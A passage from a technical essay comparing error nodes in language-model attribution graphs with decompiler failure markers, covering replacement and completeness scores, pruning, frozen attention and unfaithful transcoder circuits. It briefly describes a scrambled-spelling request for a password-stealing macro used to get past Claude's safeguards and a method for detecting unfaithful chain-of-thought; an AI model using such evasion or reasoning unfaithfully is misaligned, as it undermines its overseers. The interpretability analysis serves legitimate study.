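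An analyst who traces a path backwards therefore has to stop at an error node. Any difference in an error node from one prompt to another must have come from the prompt, so error nodes are not a second kind of input, although they look like one alongside the prompt's tokens. If 30% of a feature's input comes from errors, the graph doesn't show how that 30% got there.

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts in which some animals leave a group, such as one that starts with five dogs and loses four. To choose between "there is" and "there are", a model has to know how many remain before it writes the number. The graphs often contained a feature for the answer when it was 1, but less often when it was larger. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether the models represent small numbers in a special way or the transcoders missed the features for larger ones. If the transcoders missed those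 features, the features' effects are probably in the error nodes. But an error node has no label and no incoming edges, so the graph would not show that part of it represents a number.

### What happens without the errors

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tested what error nodes contribute by leaving them out. They trained a separate transcoder for each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model. For ten samples, they measured the KL divergence between the original model's output and the replacement model's. KL divergence is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It averaged 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them.

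Wagle and colleagues conclude that error nodes are necessary for a faithful approximation. However, if every part of the model is in place, the construction guarantees a divergence of zero apart from rounding, so the low figure of 0.0014 mainly confirms that the code works. The divergence would have been just as low with transcoders that had learned nothing.

The high figure, 46.96, is more informative, though mostly about these particular transcoders. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave them all the same probability would have a divergence from the original of at most about 10.4, assuming the usual direction of comparison and natural logarithms. The replacement without error nodes did far worse than that because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens.

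Each transcoder had only 4,096 features, the same as the number of values in the model's activation vectors, whereas the Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 per layer. Some also reproduced the MLP's output poorly. Wagle and colleagues write that every layer's transcoder explains more than 98% of the variation in that output, but their table lists 21% for layer 3 and 44% for layer 5, both among the six layers in their main analysis. If the ablation used the same six, these two transcoders may have caused much of the damage.

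The ablation therefore measures the combined effect of all of these transcoders' errors. It removes them all at once, so it can't show which ones mattered or what they contained. The paper reports the change as a 99.997% improvement, and transcoders that were even worse would probably have produced a larger one.

Leaving out the error terms does much less harm with a better dictionary. The ordinary replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues tested also runs without them, and its most likely next token matched the 18-layer model's for half of their prompts. The two results use different measures and different models, so they are only roughly comparable, but they make it unlikely that a replacement without error nodes has to fail as badly as the one for Llama 2.

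### Influence along paths

An edge describes only a direct effect. An error can also affect the output through a chain of features, so a summary of its importance has to include these indirect effects.

Ameisen and colleagues begin with a table *A* of all the edge weights. They remove the minus signs and then scale the weights so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. An entry in *A* is now the share of one node's input that comes directly from another. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Adding up the paths of every length gives the influence matrix:

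*B* = *A* + *A*<sup>2</sup> + *A*<sup>3</sup> + … = (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup> − *I*

*A*<sup>2</sup> covers paths with two edges, *A*<sup>3</sup> covers paths with three, and so on. *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum is finite because every edge leads forward through the model, so no path can loop. If the graph contains several candidate outputs, the calculation weights each by its probability.

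Here is an invented graph with one token, two features and two error nodes:

- The output takes 0.7 of its input from feature 2 and 0.3 from feature 1.
- Feature 2 takes 0.5 from feature 1 and 0.5 from an error node.
- Feature 1 takes 0.8 from the token and 0.2 from another error node.

Five paths lead to the output from a node with no inputs of its own:

| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → feature 1 → output | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
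| Token → feature 1 → feature 2 → output | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Error at feature 1 → feature 1 → output | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Error at feature 1 → feature 1 → feature 2 → output | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Error at feature 2 → feature 2 → output | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

The strengths add up to 1. The replacement score is the share that runs from the input to the output without involving an error node, here 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52. The remaining 0.48 comes from error nodes, with 0.35 entering at feature 2 and 0.13 at feature 1, so an analyst looking for what the graph leaves out would do best to start with feature 2.

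### The completeness score

The completeness score uses only the direct inputs of each node. It is the share of those inputs that comes from something other than an error node, averaged across nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. In the invented graph, the output has a weight of 1 and feature 2 has a weight of 0.7. Feature 1 has 0.3 from its direct edge plus 0.7 × 0.5 from its path through feature 2, for a total of 0.65.

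| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Feature 2 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Feature 1 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Total | 2.35 | | 1.87 |

The completeness score is 1.87 / 2.35, or about 0.80. Ameisen and colleagues say completeness gives more "partial credit". The output counts as fully explained because both of its inputs are features, even though half of feature 2's input is an error. Without the output's row, the score would be 0.87 / 1.35, or 0.64. Small graphs like this one are especially sensitive to such choices.

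So a completeness score of 0.80 doesn't mean that the graph accounts for 80% of how the model reached its answer. The replacement score is closer to that idea, but it also counts paths that run from a token to the output through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers, without passing through any feature. Even an empty dictionary would therefore usually have a replacement score above zero.

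Removing the minus signs also affects both scores. If one error node adds 5 to a feature's input and another subtracts 5, they cancel out, but each still counts as a large influence. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead, but an error that suppresses a feature would then disappear from the scores, however much it mattered. Influence is therefore best understood as a rough measure of how much passes along a path. Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the effect of removing features from the model, which doesn't directly show how well influence works for error nodes.

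### What the measurements show

The simplest measure is the size of the error relative to the MLP output being reconstructed. A common version, which Yang and colleagues call the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the average squared error by the variance of the true output. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means the transcoder does no better than always predicting the average output.

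Ameisen and colleagues report normalised errors that are probably of this type. For the 18-layer model, their largest dictionary has 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features has an error of 21.7%, although it uses more features at once, an average of 235 per token. Larger dictionaries reduced the error in both models, but Haiku, the larger model, was evidently harder to reproduce.

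These figures are averages and can hide places where the reconstruction fails almost completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where Haiku refuses a request for a malicious Office macro in which the user has scrambled the spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it is impossible to trace what led to the refusal. They suspect that the prompt is too unlike ordinary text for the transcoder to handle. An analyst studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards would often see text like this.

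Ameisen and colleagues also give replacement and completeness scores for two graphs of the 18-layer model, both made with dictionaries of 10 million features:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures are not averages. They come from a single prompt, apparently "Examiner interviews are available via", a phrase from patent correspondence that the model completes with "telephone". The general pattern has better support, because Ameisen and colleagues also compared average scores over a set of prompts. They found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement. Adding more features also helped, but each increase helped less.

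The two kinds of transcoder have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores, most likely because their paths differ in length. Suppose each feature in a chain takes 20% of its input from errors. After two features, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the path strength still comes from the token, and after four, only 41% does. The completeness scores of the two chains would be nearly the same, at 0.87 and 0.85. Consistent with this explanation, a comparison on another prompt found an average path length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

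But shorter paths are not always more accurate. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features at layer 1. The cross-layer graph also left out a pattern in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful, even though it has fewer steps and so fewer places for errors to enter. Two graphs with different replacement scores may therefore differ in how they divide up the computation as well as in how much they explain.

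Per-layer transcoders are still used for newer models. Hanna and Ameisen use them for Qwen-3, and note that cross-layer transcoders take more compute to train and need more memory. If the patent prompt is typical, errors will account for a larger share of the path strength in graphs built with per-layer transcoders, even where each feature's direct inputs look well explained.

### What pruning adds

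All of this applies to the full graph, but people usually read a pruned one. The pruning procedure ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total. It then does much the same for the remaining edges. The default thresholds are about 80% of the influence for nodes and 98% for edges, and Hanna and Ameisen use the same values for Qwen-3. Ameisen and colleagues report that usually only about one edge in 500 survives. They chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

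When they score a pruned graph, the nodes that pruning removed count as errors. They illustrate the effect with another made-up acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, completeness is 0.30 short of a perfect score. With lighter pruning the shortfall was only 0.13, so the transcoder's errors probably explain less than half of the 0.30. The rest comes from features that the transcoder found but pruning removed to make the graph readable. An analyst who sees a low score for a pruned graph should first restore some of the missing nodes. If the score recovers, the transcoder had found the explanation and pruning had removed part of it.

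Long prompts raise a similar issue because a complete graph would take up too much memory. Hanna and Ameisen therefore calculate incoming edges for at most the 7,500 most influential features. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, which counts nodes the procedure hasn't yet explored as errors. The "error" in a score can thus come from transcoder failure, from pruning, or from nodes the procedure hadn't explored.

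Pruning a feature doesn't add an error node in its place, so the graph doesn't show that the feature's influence is missing. The published pruning pseudocode also ranks all nodes together, so it removes weak error nodes along with weak features. Readers of a pruned graph therefore see only the most influential errors and have to rely on the score for the rest.

Most readers see an even smaller version of the graph, because the diagrams in published case studies combine similar features into labelled boxes and show only the parts the researchers consider noteworthy. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as the features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. Any replacement or completeness score shown with such a diagram applies to the larger graph it was drawn from.

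## What goes wrong where nothing is marked?

A decompiler prints a marker when one of its own steps fails. If every step finishes normally but relies on a false assumption, the pseudo-code is wrong and no marker appears. Error nodes come from a comparison with the original model, so they record any numerical mismatch in an MLP, including ones nobody anticipated. But a graph can reproduce all the numbers and still omit the reason for them or give a wrong one, which leaves no mismatch to record.

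### Decompiled code that looks finished

Hardware devices often report their state through a memory address whose contents change without any action by the program. C programmers declare such memory `volatile`, which tells the compiler to read it afresh every time. The compiled program contains the repeated reads but not the word. Hex-Rays' *Analysis Rules* gives an example for an ARM processor, shown here with explanatory comments:

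```
        MOV  R0, =device_ready   ; address of the variable
        LDR  R1, [R0]            ; read it once
LOOP:   LDR  R2, [R0]            ; read it again
        SUB  R2, R1              ; has it changed?
        BEQ  LOOP                ; if not, keep waiting
```

The source was probably something like this:

```
first = device_ready;
while (device_ready == first)
    ;
```

The decompiler assumes that a variable keeps its value unless the program changes it, and it can prove that R0 points to the same place throughout the loop. Under that assumption, the two reads always agree, the subtraction always gives zero, and the program can never leave the loop. The decompiler therefore removes the reads, leaving an endless loop such as `while (1);`. Hex-Rays mentions no warning for this case, and it is hard to see what would trigger one, since no step of the analysis failed. The result doesn't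 look especially odd either, because firmware often contains deliberate endless loops, for example to halt a device after a fatal error.

An analyst can fix this by marking the variable as volatile or placing it in a segment called IO, IOPORTS, PORTS or VOLATILE, but has to suspect the problem first. Hex-Rays also treats memory as constant if its segment isn't writable or has one of several dozen standard names, which usually gives cleaner code. A program that makes such memory writable and changes it while running would break this assumption, probably without any marker.

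The second example is a switch in the Windows kernel, which the forum user lvm describes in *Unsupported jump table*. Its jump table has 14 slots, numbered 0 to 13, and a guard sends all higher values to the default case. Slots 4 and 5 contain zero, and the kernel relies on an exception handler to catch any jump through them. IDA treats a zero entry as invalid, so it ends the table at slot 3.

| Slots | What the table contains | What the decompiler makes of it |
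|---|---|---|
| 0 | One block of code | Correct |
| 1–3 | A second block | Correct |
| 4–5 | Zero | Default case |
| 6–13 | The second block again, and four other blocks | Default case |

The pseudo-code therefore gives wrong behaviour for slots 6 to 13 and disconnects four blocks of code from the switch. Nothing in the thread suggests that a warning appears. The disassembly contains a clue, because the comment "switch 4 cases" is just above a comparison with 13, but decompilers normally hide that comparison once they recognise a switch.

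A red `JUMPOUT` appears for each of the two empty slots only after an analyst has found the problem and corrected the table by hand. Ghidra, by contrast, prints a warning when it cuts a table short. Hex-Rays replied that it is reluctant to accept zero entries automatically because they are specific to Microsoft's compiler and the change might produce many false positives elsewhere.

### How common are silent errors in decompiled code?

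Counting silent errors requires a program whose correct behaviour is already known. Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2019), in *The Strengths and Behavioral Quirks of Java Bytecode Decompilers*, compiled 14 open-source Java projects, decompiled them with eight decompilers, recompiled the results, and ran the projects' own tests. They call it "deceptive decompilation" when the output compiles but behaves differently from the original. The best decompiler's output compiled for 84% of classes and behaved correctly for 78%. The second figure covers only classes that the tests exercise, so the six-point gap isn't the rate of deceptive output.

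*Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation* (2020) reports that the decompiler CFR handled 1,713 of 2,397 classes correctly, or 71%. For 1,114 of these, recompiling the output gave essentially the same bytecode as the original. The other 599 gave different bytecode that passed the tests, so some of them may still contain errors that the tests missed. CFR's failures include output that didn't compile and output that compiled but failed the tests.

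Some deceptive output is marked, though. When CFR or Procyon, another of the eight decompilers, can't decompile a method, it may replace the whole method with a single `throw` statement and a comment explaining the error. The result compiles but behaves differently from the original, so it meets the definition of deceptive decompilation, even though anyone reading the code would notice the failure.

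Liu and colleagues' results allow a more direct estimate for machine code, because they measured both compilation and behaviour on the same functions. About 1% of the functions in raw Ghidra output compiled but behaved incorrectly, compared with 28% after LLM4Decompile rewrote them. The low figure for Ghidra is encouraging, but automatically generated inputs would be unlikely to expose the error in the volatile loop, which appears only when something outside the program changes the memory.

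Verified lifting offers stronger evidence than tests. "Lifting" means translating machine code into a higher-level representation, and a verified lifter also produces a proof, which other software can check, that the translation covers everything the machine code can do. Unmarked code is then supported by a proof, not just by the absence of failure markers. However, the proof depends on a formal model of the processor and its memory. If that model allows memory to change only when the program writes to it, the endless loop counts as a correct translation and the proof succeeds. The model's assumptions are explicit, though, so an analyst can check them. Lifted code also tends to be closer to assembly than pseudo-code is, so names and types are still missing.

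### How attention hides the choice of an answer

In attribution graphs, the best-documented silent errors come from the frozen attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". In the graph, features for text that follows "(b)" activate features for saying "B", which raise the probability of that answer. These links explain how the letter reached the output, but not how the model chose 1945 over the other two dates.

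The choice depends on attention. An attention head first calculates a score for every earlier token:

*s* = *x*<sub>q</sub><sup>T</sup> *W* *x*<sub>k</sub>

Here *x*<sub>q</sub> is the residual stream at the current token (the query side), *x*<sub>k</sub> is the residual stream at the earlier token (the key side), and *W* is a learned matrix. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. If the scores for the three options are 1, 4 and 1, the weights are about 0.045, 0.91 and 0.045, so the head copies almost entirely from option B.

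An attribution graph treats the attention weight of 0.91 as fixed. It shows the strong edge from "B" that results, but not why the score for B was 4. No error node marks this gap, because error nodes represent only the difference between the MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstruction of them. The graph uses the model's real attention weights, recorded on this prompt, so they have no error to mark. The gap would remain even if the transcoder had no reconstruction error.

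Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seem to respond to correct answers in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, but they did not get this explanation from the graph. They report many cases in which frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless", and say they focused their case studies on prompts where attention was less central, so the published examples probably make the problem look rarer than it is.

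Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain the scores. It uses SAEs to write the residual stream on the query and key sides as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the formula for *s* then turns the score into a sum over pairs, with one item from each side. Two tokens with 100 active features each give 10,000 feature pairs, which are ranked by size. Some pairs include an error term, so what the SAEs miss is now visible in the explanation of attention too.

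For the World War II question, the researchers found that a few heads were mainly responsible for the edges from option B. The query-side bias in these heads interacts with "correct answer" features on the key side, which suggests a general tendency to attend to correct answers. This tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C, and they consider it validated.

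The method explains the attention scores but not fully the attention weights, which also depend on how the other tokens score. It can reveal that something reduced attention to a particular token, but an analyst has to look for such effects manually. To keep track of which heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream. This makes the steps through the MLPs nonlinear, so the attributions may hold only very close to the prompt studied. They tried two alternatives that avoid this, but reconstruction errors built up and error nodes dominated the graphs.

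Kamath and colleagues' account of multiple-choice questions is also disputed. A post titled *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tests Llama 3 models on prompts that put the question first and prompts that put the options first. When the options come first, nothing the model stores at an option's position can identify that option as correct, because the model has not read the question. But the post examines only the heads with the largest direct effects on the output, and it acknowledges that a circuit using correct-answer features could work indirectly or share those heads. It also tests a different family of models, so their account may still hold for Haiku.

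Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections became zero. Over ten graphs, the altered model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens to account for 90% of the attribution. The resulting explanation is simpler, but it describes the altered model, not the original GPT-2.

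Frozen attention remains common. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that builds graphs from a model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. Neurons reproduce an MLP's output exactly, so these graphs have no reconstruction error to mark. But they still treat attention patterns as fixed, so the reason for a choice like "B" would be missing, and no error node would mark the gap. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which proposes another way to split attention scores into interpretable parts, starts from the premise that researchers lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

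### Features that something else kept inactive

A graph normally contains only features that were active on the prompt, but a feature's absence can matter just as much. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that promote saying it can't answer a question. Other features, which represent people and things the model knows about, suppress them. The "can't answer" features stay inactive for the basketball player Michael Jordan, whom the model knows about, but nothing suppresses them for the made-up name Michael Batkin.

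Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from the wording of the question and −5 from features that recognise a famous name. The total is −2, below the threshold, so its activation is zero. A graph of this prompt contains neither the feature nor the −5. There is no error either, because the inactive feature correctly adds nothing to the MLP estimate. Yet the −5 is a large part of why the model answers. If the model then invents a fact about someone it only half recognises, the graph leaves out the inhibition that an analyst would most want to know about.

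The usual remedy is to compare two prompts, such as one about Jordan and one about Batkin, and look for features that are active on only one of them. This works if the analyst has guessed which contrast matters. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces circuits in models that generate images, explains the sum that a feature receives before its threshold is applied, so it can build a graph for a feature that stayed inactive, with the −5 included. The analyst still has to find that feature in a dictionary that may contain millions.

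### A perfect reconstruction with a step missing

The problems so far are omissions. A cross-layer transcoder can also give a positively wrong account of a computation while reproducing every number. In a one-week project, a group of researchers demonstrated this on a tiny network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew how it worked. Its four inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each 1 or −1, and it determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first MLP calculates four values:

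*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The values *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. The second MLP then calculates the answer:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

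The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both MLPs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever became active. Its first-layer features recognised combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second MLP's output. Here is a simplified feature of this kind:

ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3)

The feature is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four such features, one for each input with a positive answer, are enough to produce *i* without *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*.

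Every error term is zero, so an attribution graph would have perfect replacement and completeness scores. It would also show the inputs producing the answer in one step, when the network takes two. Blocking *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* from reaching the second MLP stops the real network from giving a positive answer, but the CLT's version implies that this would change nothing. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did find the second step. Their features can't write to later layers, so they can't use this shortcut.

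The researchers blame the training penalty. In the version Ameisen and colleagues introduced, a feature's penalty depends on the length of all the vectors it writes, concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 2. All else being equal, the penalty therefore favours an early feature that also writes what a later one would have written.

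One commenter on their write-up objected that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and he wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network give different answers. The simplified features above fail this test. With *a* = 3 and the other inputs at 0, the network calculates *e* = 2 and *i* = 1, but all four features give 0. The researchers found the suggestion interesting but wouldn't define faithfulness this way. Two procedures for multiplication, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school, can agree on every input and still work differently.

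Another commenter pointed out that a single MLP could compute the same function, and asked whether the extra step matters. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task. That reply seems right for anyone using a graph to find out whether a model reasons in steps or looks up an answer. The objection is stronger for someone who only needs to predict outputs on familiar inputs.

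A third commenter had tried the fix the researchers favoured, penalising each layer's vector separately, in CLTs for Qwen-3. It made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody knows the true circuit. The same researchers found that a CLT for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also studied how Gemma 2 2B continues a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". With per-layer transcoders, the graph combined features for words about selling with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. With a CLT, the verb features were missing, and the model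 seemed to have memorised the text. Steering the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which suggests they are real. The researchers concede that the CLT's account could still be correct here.

Earlier research partly explained how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain neurons promote years later than the first one and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests whether a CLT recovers this mechanism. Many of the features it found were relevant, but the strongest one for the answer "18" mostly promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, so it could favour 62 even when the first year ended in 90. Another was active only when the first year ended in a number between 6 and 14. Goodfire suggests that part of the discrepancy may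 come from measuring each feature in isolation, and that several features together might behave more like the known neurons. An error node couldn't settle this, because it measures how far the features' combined output is from the model's, not whether the computation is split among the features as it is among the neurons.

### What happens when researchers change something

Perturbation tests can detect such faults because they check whether the replacement responds to a change as the model does, not just whether the two match beforehand. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph, measured the effect on later features, and compared it with the feature's influence in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Features with a strong influence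 in the graph therefore tend to have a strong effect in the model, but the correlation doesn't show whether the graph gets the sizes of those effects right.

The test also has limits as a search for silent errors. It keeps the attention patterns fixed in the original model too, so it can't reveal what frozen attention leaves out, and it covers only features in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues add that, with attention frozen, such experiments are almost bound to confirm direct edges, because those depend on fixed linear steps. The experiments are informative when they test indirect effects. For example, if feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C.

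A broader test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same small change in both and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity measures agreement in direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If both shifts have the same length, the squared error follows from the angle:

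2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

For comparison, predicting no shift at all would give an error of 1. The replacement is therefore a reasonable but far from exact guide to the next layer, even though it matched the original perfectly before the change.

The discrepancies grow considerably over further layers. The direction of a shift becomes gradually less accurate, while its size can become badly wrong, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators fixed. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful in the direction of shifts and worse in their size, even though they have smaller reconstruction errors. A graph with smaller error nodes may therefore be based on a slightly less faithful replacement.

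These tests don't clearly favour per-layer transcoders, although one might expect them to, given the toy network. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had similar scores for direction. The per-layer version had a smaller squared error after one layer, but its errors then built up slightly faster. Skipped steps are therefore unlikely to be the only reason that replacements respond incorrectly.

The results of the individual case studies mostly matched the graphs' predictions, but these tests were less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and checked whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the model's answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. These results support the broad outline of a mechanism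 better than its details.

### Markers that disappear afterwards

Some markers exist when the analysis finishes but never reach the reader. Hex-Rays and Ghidra both have a display option that hides casts, and Ghidra can hide its warning comments as well. Without casts, a line from the first listing would read:

```
*(a1 + 8) = a3 + a2;
```

This is easier to read, but it no longer shows that the program writes eight bytes rather than four. It also looks less like code whose types the decompiler failed to recover.

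Circuit diagrams can lose their error nodes in a similar way. Mazur and colleagues leave the error nodes out of a figure illustrating their method, and they say so in the caption. They are more careful than most with their actual graphs. They never prune error nodes, and when the procedure stops before tracing a feature's inputs, they add a separate kind of error node for the truncated part. The graphs do exclude one constant, which combines biases and similar fixed terms with a correction for attention. But that correction covers only rounding differences, and the transcoders' errors stay in the graph.

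They also merge each layer's errors across all positions in the image or text. The total is still correct, but the reader can no longer see whether large errors at different positions cancelled.

Yang and colleagues are less consistent about error nodes. They first say that each transcoder's error enters the graph as a separate node, but when they later define the graph, they list only input tokens, active features and outputs. They also say that the edges into a node add up exactly to its input, which is generally true only if the errors are included. The error nodes probably exist and the definition is incomplete, but someone who builds a graph from the definition alone would leave them out.

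*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also defines its graphs without error nodes. It uses attribution graphs to judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The method traces a few selected words in each sentence, converts the graphs into a compact numerical form, and compares that with a representation of the written text. A large difference counts as evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. If the graphs really contain no error nodes, they don't directly show whether a difference arose because the model reasoned differently from what it wrote or because the transcoder missed part of its reasoning. To keep the graphs small, the method also ignores features on unselected words, and the paper's definition includes no node for those features' contributions.

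## How precisely does an error node locate what is missing?

An error node identifies a layer and a token. If the node strongly influences the output, the features failed to reproduce something important that the MLP contributed there. But the node doesn't show what the missing part represents, and the failure may extend over several layers or have begun in an earlier one.

### Rare markers and constant ones

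Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers. With one transcoder per layer, a 20-token prompt gives 26 × 20 = 520 error nodes. Each holds a vector of 2,304 numbers.

| | Inline assembly | Error node |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One instruction | One layer at one token |
| Frequency | Absent from most functions | Present at nearly every layer and token |
| Content | An instruction with a documented meaning | A long vector with no label |
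| Scope | Every run of the program | One prompt |

Inline assembly is informative partly because it is rare. When one line of a 200-line function is in assembly, the analyst knows which line to look up. An analyst with 520 error nodes has to rank them first, and a ranking helps only if a few nodes account for most of the influence.

Suppose error nodes supply 0.40 of the path strength in each of two graphs. In the first, a single error node supplies 0.30, so the analyst knows where to start. In the second, all 520 error nodes contribute equally, which is less than 0.001 each. Both graphs have a replacement score of 0.60, so the score doesn't show whether a failure is local or general. The size of the error vectors doesn't reliably show this either, because some tokens probably produce large errors whatever the task.

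Decompiler markers identify a more specific location than error nodes do, but the cause of the problem may be elsewhere, as the faulty prototypes and stack totals showed. Casts are also common enough that an analyst has to rank them, as with error nodes.

Some newer methods locate errors less precisely. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) looks for features that describe a whole conversational turn, which should keep graphs of long conversations smaller. An error would then presumably belong to a turn, which can be hundreds of tokens long. The paper calculates completeness and replacement scores on unpruned graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Each score combines the errors from a whole graph, so it doesn't show whether they came mostly from one turn.

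### One program, one prompt

A decompiler usually works from the program file without running it, so when Hex-Rays leaves `mtsprg0` in its pseudo-code, the marker applies to every run of the firmware, whatever the input. An analyst who works out what that line does can explain it in a comment that stays correct for later runs.

An error node describes a single run, so an analyst who explains the error at layer 12 on one prompt can't assume the explanation holds after the user changes a word. But the error always concerns something that happened in the run under study, whereas a decompiler may mark code that never runs on the inputs the analyst cares about.

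Even on one prompt, the errors can change when a researcher intervenes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied SAEs for Pythia, a family of small open language models. These SAEs keep only the highest-scoring features at each token, 16 out of 32,768 in the main example, and set the rest to zero. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected. A feature that had narrowly missed selection could then have a substantial activation.

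An attribution graph holds the set of selected features fixed. Li built an alternative that predicts how that set changes. On a scale where predicting no change scores 1, this cut the median error in the predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model, the alternative was worse than the attribution graph at predicting how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs would change. The features that entered or left the set implied a larger change than the one that occurred.

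The error terms must therefore have changed as well. Features and error always add up to the true activation, so if the features' total rises by 5 and the activation rises by only 2, the error must have fallen by 3. A graph that treats errors as constants leaves out this change.

The effect depends on the type of SAE and the strength of the intervention. In a pair of SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change. Weakening a feature by a tenth, instead of removing it, changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. The models are tiny by current standards, so the exact rates may not hold for larger ones.

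### Knowing which words, but not why

An error node can correctly locate what is missing and still explain very little. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for an Office macro. The request ends with "TAhT SEaRChEs fOS AND EtEIaFTxLRS pASWORdS". In the graph, features related to refusal are active where the model's turn begins, but an analyst can't trace them back through the error nodes on the scrambled words.

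The graph correctly shows which words the features fail to explain, although most readers would have suspected those words anyway because of their odd spelling. It doesn't show why the model refused. The model may have decoded the last word as "passwords", recognised the scrambling itself as a typical attempt to get around its safeguards, or combined a faint sign of harm with the word "macro". Each of these would probably produce large errors on the same tokens.

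A model that recognises the word "passwords" might refuse the same request disguised in another way, while one that reacts to the scrambling might refuse harmless requests with strange spelling. The layers where the errors appear might help slightly to distinguish these cases, because a model has to piece a word together before it can react to the word's meaning. But both steps could leave errors in the same middle layers.

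### Circuits in which errors have incoming edges

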